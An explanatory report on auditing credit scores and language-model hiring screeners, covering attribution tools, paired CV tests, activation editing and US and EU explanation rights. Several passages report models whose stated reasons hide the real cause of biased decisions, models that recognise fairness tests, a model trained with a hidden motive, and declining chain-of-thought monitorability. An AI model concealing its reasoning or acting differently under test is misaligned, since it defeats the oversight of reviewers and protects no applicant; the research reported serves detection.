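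They first confirmed that the flaw was real by adding the tag to other images. A model counted as flawed only if this switched more than 85% of its predictions to the tagged class, while a sound model had to switch fewer than 10%. They then compared saliency maps on a scale where 1 means identical, 0.5 to 0.7 moderately similar and 0.2 to 0.4 weakly similar. The table gives average results for the hand X-rays.

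| Comparison | Gradient | Guided backpropagation | What a high number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed model on tagged images, against a map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 | The tool finds the flaw |
| Flawed model against sound model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.75 | The flaw stays hidden |
| Sound model on tagged images, against a map marking only the tag | 0.56 | 0.61 | The tool raises a false alarm |

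The maps could reveal the tag to someone who already suspected it and chose tagged images. But they also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it, so a reviewer could easily have rejected a sound model. When the planted flaw was a blurred background instead of a tag, all the methods performed poorly, even on images with that blur.

The middle row supports the paper's conclusion that the tools cannot reveal an unknown flaw less clearly than the paper suggests. A score of 0.37 means that the gradient maps of the flawed and sound models differed considerably, even without the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may help detect unknown flaws, and proposes a score for comparing how well different methods do this. A reviewer would still have trouble using such a difference, because she normally has no sound copy of the model for comparison.

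Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible flaws. The table gives the median answer on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, after a warning |
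|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more doubtful about the flawed model, but without a warning the median answer was only neutral. The median fell below neutral only for people who had been warned and could see how much the model relied on named concepts, such as a striped pattern.

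A lender can adapt this test to its own data. The validator copies the training data and adds an irrelevant input, such as whether the application arrived on an even-numbered day. She sets its values to match repayment in most cases, trains a model on the altered data and confirms that changing this input reverses many decisions. The explanation tool fails if it ranks the input low for this model, or high for a model without this flaw. The flaw should be easier to find than one in an image, because the input is listed by name. A flaw spread over several inputs would be a harder test.

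### Why attributions can be no better than guessing

Even a perfectly computed SHAP value may not answer a reviewer's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for questions about how a model's output responds when one input moves within a chosen range around an applicant's value. Their theorem applies when the reviewer has only the attribution to go on and these conditions hold:

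- The method is complete, so the values for all the inputs add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output for the baseline.
- The method is linear. If a model simply adds up separate effects, an input gets the same value as it would if the method explained its effect alone.
- The model belongs to a class flexible enough to bend in different directions at different points, as neural networks can.
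- The baseline includes some values outside the range in question.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. The example below shows how the problem arises, using four invented models that score applicants only on years at their address. The applicant has lived at theirs for five years, and the baseline is a person with zero years.

| Model | Score at 0 years | At 4 years | At 5 years | At 6 years | SHAP value for the applicant | Effect of one more year |
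|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 25 | 30 | +25 | +5 |
| B | 0 | 30 | 25 | 20 | +25 | −5 |
| C | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | +25 | 0 |
| D | 25 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 0 | +5 |

When a model has only one input, completeness alone makes the SHAP value equal to the score at five years minus the score at zero. Models A, B and C therefore all get +25, although another year would help under A, hurt under B and make no difference under C. Under D, the value is zero even though another year would help. The same problem occurs in models with more inputs because, by linearity, these curves can be added to the other inputs' effects without changing this input's SHAP values.

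For a reviewer trying to tell whether the output rises or falls, the theorem states that:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here specificity is her chance of being right when the output rises, and sensitivity is her chance of being right when it falls, each for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, while always answering "falls" gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. No rule based on the attribution alone can guarantee a better combination of the two.

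The guarantee has to cover every model in the class, so SHAP may still do well on the models that lenders train. The theorem doesn't apply to a linear score such as 10P + 5Z. A monotonicity constraint that allows the score only to rise with years at the address would exclude B and D. The reviewer would then know the direction from the constraint, but still couldn't tell A from C.

To see whether the problem arises in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approvals. They tested whether explanation methods could be used to predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

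SHAP did poorly on the question about direction. The researchers treated a high SHAP value as a sign that raising the input would raise the output. But the applicant with a payment record of 3 gets a SHAP value of −37.5 because her record is below average, and each further point would still add 10 to her score. A careful reader could avoid this mistake by checking whether the applicant is above or below the baseline, though that would not help with models B and D. People do draw such conclusions from SHAP values. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that took values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on survival.

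### Asking the model directly

A reviewer can avoid the theorem by changing the input and running the model again. Running each of the four models at six years would tell them all apart except for A and D, which would give the same score because they behave the same way near five years.

Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how many tries a reviewer needs to find out whether an output is sensitive to an input:

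chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

To test whether a model uses an input, the tester moves the input at random within a distance δ, repeats this n times, and looks for a change in output of at least ε, the smallest change that matters to her. L is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input moves. The test never gives a false alarm if the model ignores the input. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five tries give a 92% chance of detection. The number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs moved together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance above 90% takes about 20,000 tries.

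Many compliance questions take less work to answer than that. For example, the flip test and the trial of all 11 possible values of years at the address are both direct tests.

Direct tests require the reviewer to know what to test for. An attribution can help her choose inputs to try, and a direct test can then confirm or rule out the suspected problem. But the planted-flaw experiments give little reason to expect attributions to reveal every unknown problem.

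### What data scientists miss in the charts

An accurate explanation is of little use if its reader accepts whatever it shows. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP, and the other six used an explainable boosting machine, whose curves they could read directly. The researchers had built common problems into the task and asked a question about each.

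| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Age set to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 might not suit a model used today | 10 of 11 |
| Three names for the same type of federal employer | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two separate inputs | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Too few examples to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

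Participants nevertheless rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. The false ages produced a sharp peak at 38. One participant who saw it said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular and freely available.

Researchers surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience to test whether they would notice a nonsensical explanation. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the input names so that the least important input appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely than the others to voice suspicions, and they rated the model about as ready for use. Only 18% of all participants gave it a low readiness rating.

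People using the explainable boosting machine read the charts more accurately than those using SHAP, and lost more confidence in the model when they saw the scrambled names. This is some evidence in favor of readable models, though the two groups also saw different charts. Reading a chart accurately did not always lead people to question the model behind it.

### Whether the tools improve understanding

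In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) compared people with and without explanation tools. They gave 119 machine learning practitioners a similar income model with two of the same faults, the false ages and the duplicated education input. One group had no ready-made explanations and had to find or write code to investigate the model. Two groups received fixed charts, from SHAP or from an explainable boosting machine. The other two groups used interactive tools from Google and Microsoft that let them change inputs and compare cases.

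People with the fixed charts spent about a fifth as much time on the task as the group without tools, and their answers were 17% less accurate. They saved some of that time because they didn't have to write code. The loss of accuracy is more worrying because it suggests that people who investigated the model themselves learned something that people with the charts did not. The researchers think that people with charts stopped at the first plausible answer. The interactive tools did not solve the problem, and people found them harder to use. More experience did not prevent it either. Participants who answered accurately tended to be less confident and more sceptical.

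A firm could therefore ask its reviewers to write down what they expect and run a few direct tests before opening the charts. The experiment did not test this remedy, and firms may struggle to find time for it. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations. Even the organisations that used personalised recommendations rarely prioritised explainability, because daily operations came first. Lenders face stricter rules, so they may behave differently.

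### When the bias runs through a proxy

A chart is particularly easy to misread when a model is unfair through a proxy, because the protected characteristic itself may have little or no weight. One participant in the 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues concluded from the most important inputs that ethnicity and gender bias did not affect the model much. But Datta and colleagues found in the same kind of income data that relationship status can stand in for sex. Another participant questioned the high rank of marital status and asked whether a lender should approve married people and not single ones.

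The SHAP chart for 10P + 5Z would correctly show the contribution of years at the address, but it would have no entry for group. A reviewer could not tell from the chart that years at the address accounts for most of the gap between the groups' average scores. She would be much more likely to notice if the chart also divided that gap among the inputs.

A firm can test its reviewers by giving them several models without saying which are unfair. Some should be sound, some should use a protected characteristic directly, and some should use a proxy for one. Some reviewers see only the decisions, others also see the usual explanations, and the rest see the group differences as well. The test must include sound models because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

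Most firms have too few reviewers to estimate the detection rate precisely. If six out of eight reject the model with the proxy, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 97%. The two who approved it are still worth interviewing, because their reasons may show what the explanation left unclear.

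## Checking language models that screen or score people

A recruiter can give a language model a job advert and a CV and ask whether to interview the candidate. The legal questions are much the same as for a credit score, and US courts have begun to hear them. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*). The tools described so far are harder to use on a language model because they are designed for inputs that are columns in a table.

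### Why text is harder to check

A reviewer of a credit model can read the list of inputs, remove one, or give everyone the same value for it. A CV has no such list, and a candidate's sex may show in her first name, a pronoun in a reference, a women's college or a netball team. Deleting the name leaves the other clues in place.

SHAP can treat each word as an input, but words have no average value to use as a baseline. Deleting a word can also change the meaning of a whole sentence. For example, removing "not" from "did not finish the course" turns it into a qualification. A 500-word CV has 2^500 possible subsets of words, so the software can try only a tiny fraction of them. Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods disagreed more about text than about tables.

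Rewriting the prompt, the recruiter's instructions to the model, can also change the model's decisions, and some models give different answers to the same CV on different runs. The US guidance on model risk excludes generative AI, so banks have to design their checks of these models without it.

Unlike a credit score, a language model can write out reasons for its decision. A reviewer can compare those reasons with how the decision changes when she edits the applicant's CV, and sometimes with the model's internal activity.

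### The model's stated reasons

To check a model's stated reasons, the reviewer tells it to explain its thinking before it answers. She then searches this explanation, called a chain of thought, for mentions of protected characteristics, using keywords or a second language model. If the text says that a candidate may be unreliable because she has young children, the reviewer must investigate.

Finding nothing is much weaker evidence, because a model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its decision. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of anonymised CVs, cites 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues as showing that a chain of thought can rationalise a biased decision without revealing its true cause.

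Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found the same problem in hiring. They took real CVs from IT workers, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Where interview rates differed significantly between groups, they searched the models' stated reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o read them. Neither method found any mention of race or gender.

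The researchers then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, in a setting where its interview rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. For 63 CVs, changing only the demographic signal reversed the decision. Race and gender did not appear in the model's reasoning in any of these cases.

A model's mention of a demographic trait can also mislead a reviewer. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found in *Biases in the Blind Spot* that Grok 4.1 Fast discussed one race-related trait in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, while GPT-4.1 did so in 6%. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes described demographic facts as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". A reviewer would have to change those facts to find out whether they had affected the decision.

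Asking for reasons can also change the decisions. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) compared three open-weight models with reasoning switched on and off. The researchers used 5,000 records from each of three datasets on income, reoffending and credit default, and paired each record with a copy that differed only in race or sex. Reasoning removed some biases but created more. A reviewer should therefore test the model with reasoning on or off, whichever the recruiter will use.

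A model's stated reasons may also be getting less informative. According to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), about a research team at Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has reported a similar decline in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its chain of thought.

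### A paired test with 1,000 CVs

In a paired test, the reviewer makes two versions of each CV that differ in one detail and submits them to the model separately. This is the flip test for tabular models, applied to text. Social scientists have long tested human employers the same way, by sending out fictitious applications.

Suppose an invented recruiter has 1,000 CVs. The reviewer gives each one a typically White name in one version and a typically Black name in the other, and gets these results:

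| | Black name: interview | Black name: reject |
|---|---|---|
| **White name: interview** | 540 | 45 |
| **White name: reject** | 25 | 390 |

The model would interview 585 candidates under White names and 565 under Black names, a gap of two percentage points. The name changed the decision for 70 CVs, 45 in favour of the White name and 25 in favour of the Black one. McNemar's test uses only those 70:

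(|45 − 25| − 1)² / (45 + 25) = 361 / 70 ≈ 5.2

If changes in either direction were equally likely, a result this large would occur about 2% of the time, so the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. This is good evidence that the model favours the White names for these CVs and this prompt.

A paired test that changes only the name on a CV does not show why a model's scores differ. Names can suggest social class as well as race, so the reviewer should use many names and check that no single name produces the result. The test also does not show how real applicants would fare, because their CVs differ in more than their names. Like the flip test, it can miss a model that treats two names equally but marks down everyone who attended a historically Black college.

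A nonsignificant result needs just as much care. As with the random forest in Joshi's recidivism study, McNemar's test would not show a significant difference if 35 of the 70 changes went in each direction. But a language model might have changed some of those decisions even if the CVs had been identical, so the reviewer also has to submit 1,000 pairs of identical CVs and count the changes.

| Changes favouring White / Black names | Changes between identical CVs | Likely reading |
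|---|---|---|
| 45 / 25 | 10 | Names affect decisions, and White names do better |
| 35 / 35 | 10 | Names affect decisions, but neither group does better overall |
| 45 / 25 | 70 | The model is unstable, and White names still do better |
| 35 / 35 | 70 | The test cannot separate the effect of names from chance |

With 70 changed decisions, the split must be at least 44 to 26 to be significant, so a test of this size would miss a gap smaller than 1.8 percentage points. Testing several traits makes false alarms more likely, and the usual correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. If the reviewer had tested three traits, the recruiter's result would no longer be significant.

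### What large paired tests have found

Gao and colleagues ran this kind of test on 14 language models, with 24,024 pairs for each. They invented candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs and asked each model for a one-word answer. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured the White name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. Most of the newer models also favoured women.

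The results varied even between models from the same company. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, while its larger Llama-3.3-70B had almost none. A recruiter therefore has to repeat the test whenever its supplier changes the model. A gap in favour of Black or female candidates is also a compliance problem.

Testing only for race and sex bias can miss bias against other groups, such as disabled people. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on candidates for 177 occupations, explicitly stating each candidate's characteristics. Post-trained models, which have been taught to follow instructions and human preferences, selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than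 others.

Wang and colleagues also compared ten models with their versions from before post-training. Post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disability. It also made the models far more responsive to qualifications, which the earlier versions barely took into account, so a recruiter could not avoid the problem by using those versions.

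### Noise, and models that recognise a test

Random variation can be larger than the effect a reviewer is looking for. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had models score 572 unchanged CVs seven times and draw up a shortlist of five for each job. On average, a single run left out 30% of the candidates on GPT-6 Luna's usual shortlist and 18% of those on GPT-6.1 Sol's. Adding a name or demographic label caused about as many changes to Luna's shortlists and fewer to Sol's. Neither model showed a significant demographic effect on scores or ranks, but Ul Haq and colleagues warn that this does not prove there was no bias.

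The researchers also tested JEV, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Its shortlists changed by only 3% between runs, so even demographic differences of less than half a point on a 100-point scale were detectable. A stable model can look more biased than an unstable one simply because its biases are easier to measure.

A model may also behave differently when a test is obvious. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models. When a model was shown four applications that were identical except for names associated with different races, it ranked all four equally every time. It did the same when only a hobby differed. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. When the applications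 also differed in quality, they described it that way only 2% of the time.

Submitting the two versions of a CV separately avoids that giveaway. Vohra and Ravikiran also did this, asking for ratings and yes-or-no decisions, and found no significant demographic difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons after correcting for multiple tests. To check that their method could find bias, they planted differences of known size in the triage rankings. They recovered a difference of half a rank almost exactly, but could not distinguish a tenth of a rank from zero. Candidates listed first gained about 0.11 of a rank, so order seemed to matter at least as much as race.

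However, their prompts were short, and Karvonen and Marks had found that short prompts can hide bias. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the four open-weight models in that study had racial gaps below about two percentage points. Adding Meta's name, a location and a description of the company's culture raised the gap for one of them, Mistral Small 24B, from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Those gaps disappeared when the models had to give reasons, but returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates.

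Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but removing it made little difference. They tested models from 2025 and earlier, so the newer models in Vohra and Ravikiran's test may be fairer, or that test may not have used a realistic prompt. A recruiter can find out which is true of its own system by running the paired test with the exact prompt it plans to use.

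Changing names is not enough if the model can infer race from other details. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added one line saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni technology network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The open-weight models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. A recruiter that hides names from its model could still get decisions that depend on race.

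### Searching for biases nobody suspected

A paired test covers only the details the reviewer thinks of changing. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for others. Their software works in four steps:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests traits that might affect a decision, such as religion or a formal writing style.
2. For each trait, it writes two versions of many applications, one with the trait and one without. Another model discards traits whose versions differ in other ways.
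3. The model under test decides on both versions, and McNemar's test, corrected for the number of traits, shows whether one version does better.
4. A language model reads the stated reasons wherever the decision changed. If more than 30% of them cite the trait, the software drops it, because the aim is to find biases that the reasons leave out.

The researchers tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. In one pair of loan applications, a single sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model described the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious problem in one version and acceptable in the other. Overall, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in its reasons for only 12.4% of the changed decisions.

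The search also found traits that earlier studies had not tested. One model favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job did not require it. In loan decisions, Gemma 3 27B favoured applicants with good English by 4.8 points and those who wrote formally by 4.4 points. A lender would need to investigate the English effect, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars discrimination based on national origin, and fluency in English can be a proxy for it.

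To see how much the search misses, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain applicants and not mention doing so. The software found 34 of these 40 planted biases, or 85%. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose which traits to plant, so the result is only weak evidence about traits that the software would never suggest. The software's versions of an application can also differ in unintended ways. The quality check removed 42% of the suggested traits for this reason and probably missed some.

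A reviewer checking compliance should keep the traits that the fourth step drops. If a model rejects loan applicants because of their religion, the lender has a compliance problem whether or not the model's stated reasons mention religion.

Some employers use a language model only to summarise CVs and leave the decision to a person. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) tested this use with 1,073 invented CVs and nearly a million summaries generated under different candidate names. The researchers separated the facts in each summary from the evaluative language and found that bias came mainly from the evaluative language. A reviewer who checked only the facts could therefore approve summaries that praised equally qualified candidates differently. The reviewer would also need to compare the wording of summaries of the same CV under different names.

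### Finding and removing race inside the model

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through a series of layers to produce an answer. Researchers with access to the activations can look for information about race or sex and test whether it affects the decision.

Karvonen and Marks first ran texts with White and Black names through a model and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to race. They then edited the activations for each new CV so that it fell midway between the two groups:

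v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction for race, scaled to a length of 1, ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u, and b is the midpoint between the average positions of White and Black names. If White names average 4 and Black names average 2, b is 3, and the edit moves a CV at 3.8 and a CV at 2.1 to 3. Everything at right angles to u stays the same. The researchers made this edit at every layer and for every piece of text, and did the same for gender.

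Instructions not to discriminate had failed, but the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually to below 1 point. It also reduced the gap between colleges, even though the researchers had found the direction using separate texts that signalled race in other ways. This supports the view that the models were responding to race and not just to the colleges' reputations.

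The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. In settings without bias, it changed the share of candidates accepted by at most 1.8 points. The experiment covered only Black and White candidates and only men and women, so a recruiter worried about age or disability would need to find and test directions for those traits.

Finding information about race inside a language model does not prove that the model uses it, just as finding it in a credit model's inputs does not. The evidence here is stronger because removing the information changed the language model's decisions.

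### Turning internal activity into words

Newer tools translate activations into sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that uses two extra copies of a language model. The first copy reads an activation and writes a description of it. The second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstructions, on the theory that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of its information.

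Text descriptions of a model's activations can reveal what the model has inferred about a person. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that these descriptions include traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the context implies them. A reviewer could use the descriptions to check whether a model had inferred a candidate's sex from an anonymised CV, then edit the relevant details and see whether the decision changed.

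These descriptions may also help the tester find out whether a model recognised her test. In 16% of cases in one Anthropic safety test, the descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested, though it never said so. The figure for ordinary conversations was below 1%.

Anthropic tested the tool on a model it had trained to have a hidden motive. Investigators who had the tool but not the model's training data found the motive only 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those without the tool. The tool's descriptions can also be false. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that did not appear in the text. A reviewer can catch an invented quotation by checking the CV, but an invented motive is much harder to disprove. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

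Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in its safety checks. Lindsey writes that concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's activations directly. So far, most of the evidence for these tools comes from safety research, not from decisions about job applicants or borrowers.

Most recruiters could not use tools that need access to a model's activations if they buy a commercial model and can see only the text it produces. Karvonen and Marks faced the same limit, so they measured bias in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but edited activations only in open-weight models.

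## How explanations for the affected person differ

A person refused a loan wants to know why, whether the lender made a mistake, and what to do next. Developers and reviewers want to know whether the model's overall pattern of decisions complies with law and policy. The same formula or SHAP values can help answer both sets of questions, but the two explanations contain different facts.

| | For developers and reviewers | For the affected person |
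|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether the lender may use the model | Understand, correct or contest a decision, or get a better one next time |
| Timing | Before use, and again when the model changes | After a decision |
| Reader | Validators and lawyers with access to tests and data | Someone with no training and no access to the model |
| Scope | All applicants, all inputs and the results for each group | One decision and a few inputs |
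| What the lender may withhold | Nothing that bears on the rule, though readers may have to keep it confidential | Often the formula, minor inputs and other people's data |
| What makes it good | It would reveal a breach if there were one | It is true of this decision, easy to understand and useful to this person |

### One refusal and three comparisons

The invented lender scores applicants as 10P + 5Z, where P is the payment record and Z is the number of years at the address, and approves those who score at least 90. Suppose an applicant has a payment record of 6 and has spent three years at her address. She scores 60 + 15 = 75, so the lender refuses her. To identify its main reason for refusing her, the lender has to compare her with somebody.

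*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes two comparisons suggested in the official commentary on Regulation B. The lender can look for the inputs on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The average approved applicant is another natural choice for comparison, but is not one of the commentary's two.

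| Compared with | Their P and Z | Points lost on payment record | Points lost on address | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average approved applicant | 8.5 and 5 | 25 | 10 | Payment record |
| Applicant who just passed | 6.5 and 5 | 5 | 10 | Years at address |
| Average of all applicants | 6.75 and 4.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | Neither |

A lender can list both inputs if there are only two, but if there are 300 and room for four reasons, its choice of comparison determines which reasons the applicant doesn't see.

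Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing her with someone who only just passed. This comparison fits her refusal best, because the two shortfalls add up to the 15 points she needed. Comparing her with the average approved applicant, who scored 110, makes her payment record look like the main obstacle, although it is only half a point below that of someone who only just passed. Barocas and colleagues still see some value in comparisons with a broad population, because these tend to pick out an applicant's most extreme weaknesses. She may deserve to know what counted most heavily against her even if she can't easily change it.

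The choice of comparison also lets the lender avoid awkward reasons. Few people would question a refusal over late payments, but a refusal that cites how long the applicant has lived at an address might lead someone to ask how the rule affects group B, whose members move more often. The lender should choose a comparison before it sees which reasons each one produces.

A counterfactual explanation shows that the applicant would have passed with a payment record of 7.5 or with six years at the address, and it doesn't need such a comparison group. It is more useful if she plans to apply again, but it doesn't show which input lowered her score more.

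### What US lenders have to say

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons in an adverse action notice, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a list of key factors. The notices rarely contain more than four reasons. Only the Fair Credit Reporting Act makes four a firm limit, but Barocas and colleagues write that lenders also observe it in practice under Regulation B.

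The lender must disclose its actual reasons and may not leave out a principal one, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. According to the official commentary, a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. The invented lender could comply without telling the applicant that three more years would have been enough. If a model penalised both very short and very long stays, she wouldn't know from the notice whether hers was too short or too long.

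The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) once gave lenders more guidance on how these duties apply to machine learning. Announcing a circular in May 2022, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders could not use the checklist on its sample form when the listed reasons did not fit. For example, a lender that refused someone because of unusual spending could not tick "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" just because it was the closest item on the form.

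The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew together. The law firm Krieg DeVault says the agency's position is that it should reissue lawful guidance only if this is necessary to reduce compliance burdens.

Withdrawing the circulars did not change the Act or Regulation B. A lender that cannot tell which inputs led to a refusal still cannot disclose its actual reasons. But lenders and applicants no longer have current guidance from the agency on how to apply the rule to a complex model, and an applicant challenging a vague notice has to argue from the regulation. The Act also covers only credit, so a job candidate rejected by a language model cannot use the Act to demand reasons.

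### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, including hiring decisions, that have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets the person request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

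Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it does. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK. An automated assessment by the credit information company Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

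Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company objected that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK only her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". That score suggested very good credit, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal.

A court in Vienna appointed an expert to advise it on what further information CK should get. The expert wanted the company to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

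The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this requirement, and the system's complexity did not excuse the company from explaining it. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

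By that standard, it might be enough to tell the applicant who scored 75 that either six years at the address or a payment record of 7.5 would have led to approval. A US notice could leave out both figures.

The explanation must also cover what was "actually applied", so Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the score it disclosed and the one that led to the refusal. A recruiter that uses a language model to write its rejection letters could have a similar problem, since Karvonen and Marks found that models' stated reasons can omit race even when it changed the decision.

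The company that calculated an applicant's score may have to provide the explanation, even if another company turned the applicant away. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, describes an earlier ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. Under that ruling, calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

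### Article 86 and its uncertain start

The EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation that can apply even when a person makes the final decision. Under Article 86 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*), the organisation that used an AI system must give the affected person, on request, a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that rely on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those for credit scoring, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

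Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc therefore argues that Article 86 matters only when someone cannot get an explanation under the GDPR. This might happen when a loan officer reads a score but also weighs other evidence and sometimes overrules the score. If the officer nearly always follows the score, the SCHUFA ruling suggests the GDPR already applies.

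It is unclear when the right takes effect, but on a plain reading of the law, people have had it since 2 August 2026. That remains the AI Act's general starting date, and the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. The 2026 omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

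However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. A lender could argue that none of its systems legally counts as high-risk until then. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring, and that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 by name if they had wanted to delay it. The reason given in the omnibus for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities are missing, but a lender hardly needs either to explain one refusal. The applicant's argument seems somewhat stronger, but the text supports both readings.

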